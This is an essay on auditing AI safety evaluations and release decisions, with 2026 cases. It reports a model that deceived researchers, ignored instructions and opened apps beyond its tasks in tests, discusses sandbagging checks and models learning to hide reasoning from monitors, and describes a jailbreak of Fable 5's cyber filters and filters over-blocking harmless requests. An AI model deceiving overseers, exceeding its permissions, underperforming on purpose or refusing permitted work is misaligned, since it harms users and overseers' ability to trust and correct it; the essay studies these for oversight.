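In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests stopped a launch, which would rarely happen if developers always responded to incentives as the worst schools did. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

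OpenAI's staff looked for problems and found them, and the company gave up a launch. This is good evidence against the most cynical prediction, that a company's own tests will always produce the results that suit it.

This case is weaker evidence about dangerous capability evaluations, because the tests measured conduct. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. But a model that is very good at hacking may be just as pleasant to use as one that is not. The cancellation was also easier for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month.

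OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 are more relevant, since both were about dangerous abilities. Moonshot's decision to publish its higher hacking score is also relevant. But like the GPT-6.1 Astra case, these cases show only what companies did with unwelcome results they already had, whereas weak elicitation prevents such results from appearing.

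### Where the comparison with schools is weak

There are thousands of schools but only a few leading AI developers, so journalists, regulators and rivals can follow each developer closely, and one caught distorting a result would stand out. But most of the school findings came from statistics on thousands of classrooms or pupils, and a handful of companies that each release a few models a year is too few for that kind of analysis.

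AI tests are also much easier to repeat than school exams. A pupil who takes an exam twice has learned something in between, may be tired, and may not care the second time. Testers can run the same version of a model a thousand times from the same starting point, or change one condition and keep the rest the same. This makes luck a much smaller problem than in a school exam, provided the test has enough tasks. But a developer could also run a test many times and report the result it liked best.

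The most important difference from school testing is that outsiders can retest a model after its release. Many school districts refused to take part in a study of score inflation, but nobody needs Moonshot's permission to test a model whose weights are public.

Outside evaluators can learn a lot about a model, as the tests of Kimi K3 show. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when British and American testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On ExploitBench, the V8 test that GPT-6 Astra later completed, K3 did not manage to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks. The private evaluator Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was much more reliable in long hacking tasks than the open models Irregular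 had tested before, although in some runs it did not turn its research into a working attack.

Retesting is a weaker check on closed models. The public gets a version with safeguards, so a low score may only mean that the safeguards worked. The government comparison tested the US models with those safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. Outsiders cannot retest a model that a company does not release.

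Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, so a retest that then finds a dangerous ability comes too late to prevent the release. The two governments tested Moonshot's K3 before its weights were public, when a bad result could still have changed the decision to release them.

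## Checking whether a result has been distorted

Education researchers detected score inflation by giving pupils a second test that nobody had prepared them for. A reviewer of an AI evaluation can do the same with a model, and can also bring in a second team, follow what happens after release, look at results close to the threshold and trace changes to the rules. The checks that involve running the model come first because they give the strongest evidence. A reviewer without access to the model can still do the others.

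### Unseen tasks

For an audit test, the reviewer needs new tasks that measure the same ability as the official ones. The new tasks should be about as hard as the official ones, and the reviewer has to keep them from the people who train the model.

In an invented example, a company removes hacking material from a model's training data, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its official test has a threshold of 75 percent, above which the model needs extra safeguards. A reviewer runs the model with and without the removed material on both sets of tasks:

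| | Official test | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the material | 90% | 88% |
| Trained without it | 60% | 82% |
| Drop | 30 points | 6 points |

The scores of 90 and 88 suggest that the two sets are about equally hard. The model's score fell by 30 points on the official test but only 6 on the unseen tasks, so 20 percent of the drop carried over (6 ÷ 30). Researchers calculate the same ratio for gains in school scores. The model now scores below the threshold on the official test but still above it on the unseen tasks. The removed material was probably close to the official tasks, and the model probably kept most of its general hacking skill.

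With few tasks, though, luck could produce much of this pattern. The table gives approximate 95 percent ranges for the same percentages with different numbers of tasks. A negative number means the true change may have gone the other way.

| Tasks in each set | Drop on unseen tasks | Extra drop on the official test | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −16 to 28 points | −9 to 57 points | Very little |
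| 50 | −8 to 20 | 3 to 45 | The official score fell further, but hacking ability may not have fallen at all |
| 200 | −1 to 13 | 13 to 35 | The official score fell much further, and ability probably fell a little |
| 1,000 | 3 to 9 | 19 to 29 | Ability fell, but by far less than the official score |

Sampling error can also change whether a model is judged to be above the threshold. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 tasks, a score of 82 percent has a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95 percent range of about 71 to 93, which includes the threshold of 75. With 1,000 tasks, the range is about 80 to 84, so the model is clearly above the threshold.

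These ranges treat the two models' results as independent, but both models attempt the same tasks, so the reviewer can learn more by looking at which answers changed. Suppose that, of 50 unseen tasks, the model trained without the material failed three that the other model solved, with no changes in the other direction. Three changes would all go the same way by luck one time in four, so this is weak evidence. Running the same 50 tasks a hundred times would not solve the problem, because luck also affects which tasks someone wrote.

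A low carry-over can mislead even when the sets are large. If the company removed material about web browsers and the unseen tasks are mostly about phones, the model may really have lost its skill with browsers despite the low carry-over. The reviewer then has to check what the company claimed, because the model could be worse at attacking browsers without being much worse at hacking in general.

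Equal scores on both sets are only partly reassuring. They suggest that the company did not tune the model to the official tasks. But if the same team tested the model on both sets with poor tools, both scores would be too low and would still match.

### A second team with the same model

To check for weak elicitation, another team has to test the same version of the model using its own prompts and tools. The team also needs a version without refusal training and about as much time as a serious attacker would spend. Ideally, the team does not know the original score, because it may otherwise stop once it has matched that score.

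A much higher score from the second team suggests that the developer did not try hard enough and, unless the model cheated, shows what the model can do. A matching score is weaker evidence, since both teams may have stopped too soon. Even a lower score would not show that the developer had tried hard enough, because the second team usually has less experience with the model.

A model that deliberately does badly could fool both teams. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a score.

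METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. This check depends on the developer's honesty, but a false written answer is harder to explain away later than an omission.

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use and warns that feeding the results of such monitoring back into training will teach models to hide their reasoning. A reviewer who relies on this check should therefore ask whether the developer has used its results in training.

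### Evidence after release

Once a model is public, its users may get it to do things that testers thought it could not do. Watching for such cases requires few resources, but it takes time and depends on people reporting what they find.

A surprising success does not prove that anyone distorted the original result, because users may have had better tools than existed when the testers did their work. To check, a reviewer can rerun the old test on the old model with the tools available at the time. If the score is still much higher than the official one, the testers missed something they could have found.

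A lack of reported incidents is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have worked and few people tried to get round them. If the company never releases the model, outsiders may have nothing to observe.

A later review can also change the assessment of safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The gap affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The original rating may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who checked only the model's capabilities would not have found the error.

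The test logs deserve the same attention. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review it started after problems at OpenAI. Internet access can inflate a score if the model looks up the answers.

### Results just below the threshold

Researchers detected altered exam marks in New York from the bump in the number of marks at 65. To look for a similar bump in AI results, a reviewer needs every result near a threshold, including those the developer did not publish.

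If results close to a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, all five out of five will fall just below it about 3 percent of the time. At least four will fall below it about 19 percent of the time, which is too often to be suspicious. Few developers have even five close results on one threshold, and results from related versions of a model are not independent. Results can also cluster just below a threshold without any distortion when a capability rises steadily and the developer tests it often.

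A reviewer can learn more from a single result by asking how else the company could have calculated it. Suppose there are nine reasonable ways to analyse the same data, and six of them put the model above the threshold. If the company reports only one of the other three, that would be a bad sign, even with results for only one model. It would be much less worrying if the company had chosen its method before seeing the data.

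### Changes to the tests and thresholds

The reviewer should also collect dated copies of the tests, scoring rules and thresholds, and find out who had seen provisional results before each change. A change is suspicious if it comes after a provisional result, helps the company and makes it impossible to calculate the result under the old rule. A company can avoid most of this suspicion by reporting the result under both rules.

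Some changes are necessary, such as replacing a saturated test, and developers will often notice the saturation just as they are deciding about a new model. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to make strict ones. But he thinks companies should need a much stronger reason to do so than they do now, especially when a decision is pending.

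Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes since February to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He is more concerned about the weapons threshold, which now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise and not other ways it could help. A reviewer cannot tell from the dates alone why Anthropic made either change.

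### The February report and the staff survey

The dispute over the research threshold lasted much longer, and it shows how these checks work when the tests have saturated and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from automated research "very low". The company wrote in the summary that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key fields. In the body, it made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

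Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluator METR, examined the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the model's tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent.

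This was a serious flaw. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 percent chance of a dangerous ability, which is far from a "very low" risk, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and the survey would have looked unanimous.

Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic did not ask the other 11 to reconsider, though some of them may also have misread the question. Checking only the high answers could lower the number of high answers but not raise it. New York's rule for maths and science exams had the same flaw when it made teachers re-mark papers just below the pass mark.

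Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but one of the five never directly said whether it did, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its opening said that staff's answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these smaller problems than the choice of answers. It was more sceptical that staff could judge AI's effect on their work, since its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard that is.

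Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's other main objection, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation. For example, models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its verdict, and that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict on this evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low. By then METR had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This was a good use of evidence from after release, though it came too late to inform the release decision. Neither the report nor the review covered the more capable Claude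 Mythos Preview, so readers could not learn about that model from them.

Anthropic was expected to acknowledge the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that assumed these corrections. It also suggested some inexpensive changes: asking more people, using neutral wording, and letting people give any percentage or at least choose "below 1 percent".

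### The August report

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. The company rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February. A blogger who read all 186 pages found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

One replacement was CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8.

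These scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. That is a sensible way to prevent saturation, but the scores no longer measure how much of the original work a model can do. If Anthropic had removed half the problems, Mythos Preview's 54.8 percent on the rest would be about 77 percent on the full set.

Anthropic also tracked its models on AECI, its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic did not think AI had caused the jump.

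The private version of the report was less certain than the public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. Brinsa recounts that METR, which derived its figure of 1.97 from the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is the strongest criticism of the August report, because the public statement was a definite answer to a question the data could not settle.

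In 2025, Anthropic applied a rule to Claude Opus 4 that required a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Under that rule, a figure of 1.97 would have been a reason to act.

Anthropic's defence is that the research threshold has a different purpose. In the August report, it called a doubling of progress "a potential early warning" rather than evidence that the danger had arrived. The danger it means is a runaway process that achieves the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year. On this view, a small error in measuring whether progress has doubled matters less. But a company that waits until it is sure before giving the warning loses most of the benefit of an early one.

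### METR's assessment from inside

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The finding was narrower, because it covered only well-specified tasks. METR also said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Most but not all of the METR team shared the central conclusion.

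The public evidence was mainly AECI, which METR used to reach its estimate of 1.9. The margin of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Checking alternative calculations works here because it shows that reasonable methods give answers on both sides of two, so AECI alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed that line.

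Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newer, unreleased models makes it much harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. One could still argue this from the public models alone. He also notes that Anthropic, in its documents for two recent models, had put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 and at about 1.7. An outsider who saw only those documents would have been relying on an outdated estimate.

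METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits and stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

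Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its scepticism about the February survey.

The two figures do not necessarily conflict. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives a rough calculation. Progress comes from more computing and better methods, so doubling its pace without extra computing requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. She says the true number could be substantially higher or lower, so the closeness of her estimate to the staff's 12 is only mildly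 reassuring.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Part of the disagreement is about how to apply the threshold. As Cotra describes the July policy, overall progress has to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR used a slightly different baseline, the average rate over a fixed period. If the fastest sustained rate was 15 percent higher than that average, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.65. If AI was already adding 10 percent to progress during that period, it would rise to about 2.1.

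It is also unclear how much of the speedup must come from AI. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which falls short of a doubling. If only AI's contribution counts, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. On Cotra's reading, a plausible link to AI is enough, so the full doubling counts.

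She concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which is firmer than METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed it.

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety to an amended filing in early November, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

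The policy allows for expected progress, but if Anthropic relies on that, its August statement looks incomplete. It put its speed-up just below two and expected better models soon, so it needed to explain why it did not already expect to reach two. It may have had a good reason, since three months is a long time in this field and it had new models to learn from. Readers cannot judge that without seeing its August forecasts.

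The change of audience also makes the November statement harder to interpret. Leaving a known risk out of a securities filing can bring lawsuits, while faster research may appeal to investors. Both would encourage Anthropic to declare the threshold met. In a safety report, Anthropic has a reason not to declare it, because the company planned to have several demanding protections ready by the time the threshold was met. These include much stronger security research and comprehensive logs of AI development that it can search for threats. Mowshowitz thinks the company was not close to completing all of them.

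Anthropic did not contest METR's main findings. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of them matched his own views, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

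METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Some of that material concerned why METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The threshold depends on whether AI was responsible, so readers can't see part of the case for the verdict.

Better tests could reduce the reliance on METR's judgement, but they are getting harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models. Nobody outside Anthropic has tried an audit test or a second round of elicitation on the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to run those models.

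## Reviewing a decision after it has been taken

A reviewer has to work out what the test showed, what people inferred from it, what else they knew, what burdens the decision imposed and on whom, and what everyone did next. The reviewer should judge the people who decided by what they knew at the time or could easily have found out, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether a decision was reasonable.

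The US government's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a good case to work through. They were expensive, and the government and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of them.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected organisations, which used it for cyber defence.

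By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. This safeguard result showed that the filters could fail on some requests, but not how much an attacker would gain when they did.

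*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the government. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

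On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

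### Two accounts of what the finding meant

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

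Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

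Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. At least eight weaker models also reproduced the single demonstration of an exploit.

This is strong evidence that the demonstration did not show a danger unique to Fable 5, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But it's much weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the task was saturated. The Amazon researchers might have found a way to use the model's full abilities but tried it only on easy tasks.

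A better test would use tasks too hard for the weaker models. These results are invented:

| Set-up | Hard hacking tasks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80 |
| The best older public model | 30 |
| Fable 5 with its filters working | 2 |
| Fable 5 with the bypass | ? |

An attacker would gain little by choosing Fable 5 if the missing number were 30 or less, but the administration's description would be about right if it were close to 80. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but neither Anthropic nor the officials who say otherwise have published a comparison like this.

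Anthropic also had a lot to gain from its conclusion, since its best models were off the market while it was preparing to sell shares. It already knew which flaws to look for by the time of the comparison, and a weaker model does better when someone points it at the right code. An outside team could check this by giving every model the same requests and the same number of attempts.

Anthropic has some support from within the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for them to say about a model their own department had just restricted, which makes their assessment more believable, but the only public account of it comes from Anthropic.

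### Which of the three cases was it?

Under the three-case rule, a bad outcome can come from a flawed measurement, behaviour that changed because of the stakes, or a harmful decision based on an accurate result. Amazon's finding was accurate within its scope. The bypass worked, and Anthropic trained a new filter to stop it.

If officials took the finding as proof that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, the measurement was inadequate, because it included no comparison with other models. If they knew that other models could do the same and restricted Fable 5 anyway, the measurement was adequate and the decision has to be defended on other grounds. Their public statements fit the first explanation better. But Jassy had told Bessent that the worry applied to every leading model, and Anthropic was making the same point on 12 June, so someone should have asked for a comparison, which CAISI could have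 run, before the letter went out.

This comparison matters more because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made that margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many successful bypasses will therefore reach only something harmless.

Suppose one filter blocks 100 kinds of request, all dangerous, and a second blocks those plus 900 harmless kinds. If attackers can get 1 percent of the blocked kinds past each filter, they will get one kind past the first and ten past the second, nine of them harmless. An official who counted bypasses would recall the model with the more cautious filter, and developers would soon learn to shrink their safety margins.

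### What else officials knew

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards. None found a method that worked broadly. That should have made officials somewhat sceptical of a report that someone had fully bypassed the safeguards within two days, though outside testers sometimes miss things.

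Officials also had worries largely unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

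On the day of the order, an official gave Axios yet another reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

These reasons call for different remedies. A new filter would fix the bypass, but it wouldn't prepare government networks or settle a disagreement about who should have Mythos. The order also covered Mythos 5, which never had most of Fable 5's filters, so I think the bypass was probably only part of the reason for it. When Commerce let a group of US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, its letter mentioned "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which also suggests a worry about who could get the model.

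Some people suspected that the export controls were retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The unequal treatment looks bad, but it may have an innocent explanation. GPT-5.5 could match what Amazon demonstrated, but by Anthropic's own account it could not match what Mythos 5 could do without filters. An official could reasonably worry more about gaps in the filters when the model behind them is stronger.

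### What the lawyers made of it

Legal commentators disagreed about how far Commerce had stretched its powers. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible but the facts unclear. He wrote on 15 June, before any outsider had seen the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce had previously used such private letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never so broadly.

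The letter made the order look weaker when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The main legal question is whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it over the internet when the weights never leave the company's servers. The article calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

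No court ruled on whether Commerce could legally do this. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from the company's lawyers at Spencer Fane. Even a ruling would not have settled whether the decision was a good idea.

### What 18 days without access cost

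Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it when it was shut down. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm in its lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Companies make such claims when they want an urgent injunction, and nobody tested this one. The models had also been out for only three days before the shutdown, so few customers can have come to depend on them completely.

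The order also harmed security, because the organisations with Mythos 5 were using it to defend computer systems and lost it for at least two weeks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who had read Amazon's findings and called the order an "own goal".

Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access without warning. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, but a hospital choosing a supplier has to plan for losing access whatever the reason.

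The benefits of the shutdown are harder to see, because attacks that never happened leave no record. It stopped anyone from using the bypass, which was very valuable unless weaker models gave the same help. It may also have given government agencies time to fix their own systems.

A fair review should also compare the shutdown with milder measures, as well as with doing nothing. Maldonado suggests that the government could have shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence, given it a fixed time to repair the filter, and meanwhile restricted only the behaviour in question. Officials would reply that they asked first and Anthropic refused, but with a 90-minute deadline it's hard to tell a refusal from a request for more information.

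### The new filter and the harm from over-blocking

Anthropic's new filter stops the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models can do what the bypass allowed, programmers are getting worse service for very little extra safety. The filter may still have been worth building, because it helped restore access to the model.

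Over-blocking was already a serious problem in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85 percent. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most.

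This loosening should not be counted as a result of the June order, because the biology filters were separate and came first. Anthropic had already said in its launch post that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that it aimed to reduce the mistakes.

Over-blocking affects so many people because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users ask a million biology questions a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the filter blocks 900,000. Cutting that by 85 percent leaves 135,000 blocked. Even if the filter still catches all 100 dangerous questions, more than 99.9 percent of the questions it blocks are harmless. Blocking them may be justified, since Anthropic's tests found that the model could give someone making a biological weapon "significant uplift". But to judge the August change, a reviewer would also need to know how many dangerous questions the looser filter misses, and the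 85 percent figure covers only the handovers.

### A scale for judging safeguard failures

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe how bad a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief UK, and uses four measures. The June dispute would look roughly like this:

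| Measure | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the bypass take someone beyond existing tools? | No further than weaker models | To the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth: for how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work would it take to turn it into an attack? | Little public detail | Little public detail |
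| Discoverability: how easily could others get hold of it? | One bypass, shared privately | Six companies found a workaround |

The most important disagreements are about capability gain and breadth, and testers could measure both. On 12 June, measuring them would have been more useful than arguing about whether the model was a cyber weapon.

A bypass's rating depends heavily on how the scale combines the four measures. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 4. A bypass that gives experts enormous new abilities but is very hard to find and use might score 4, 4, 0 and 0. One that anyone can find and use, but that gives them no new abilities, might score 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both average 2, even though a hostile government could do great damage with the first and the second adds nothing to what anyone can do. A bypass with no capability gain should get the lowest rating whatever its other scores.

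Like Moonshot's rule of staying behind its rivals, the capability-gain measure becomes looser as other models improve. That makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one model, because a restriction achieves little once attackers have good alternatives, but it's a poor guide to the total danger. Some of the companies drafting the scale will also have their own models rated on it. If a CJS-4 rating ever triggers a recall, some cases that deserve a CJS-4 will probably be rated CJS-3 to avoid one.

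### Does this amount to licensing?

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad release.

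The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June executive order's testing programme is now voluntary in name only. The R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, agrees that the Fable order amounted to the mandatory clearance the executive order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 was released. These groups rarely agree about AI policy.

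"Licensing" is accurate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence. GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI agreed to a request and nobody has shown that the government threatened it. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two models after a similar request. If developers can't safely release a model over the government's objections, they need its permission, whatever the executive order says.

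Two cases in one month could both have been emergencies, and the administration's rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this has become routine. The process in June also lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable for the applicant, such as published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to one person holding this power without rules.

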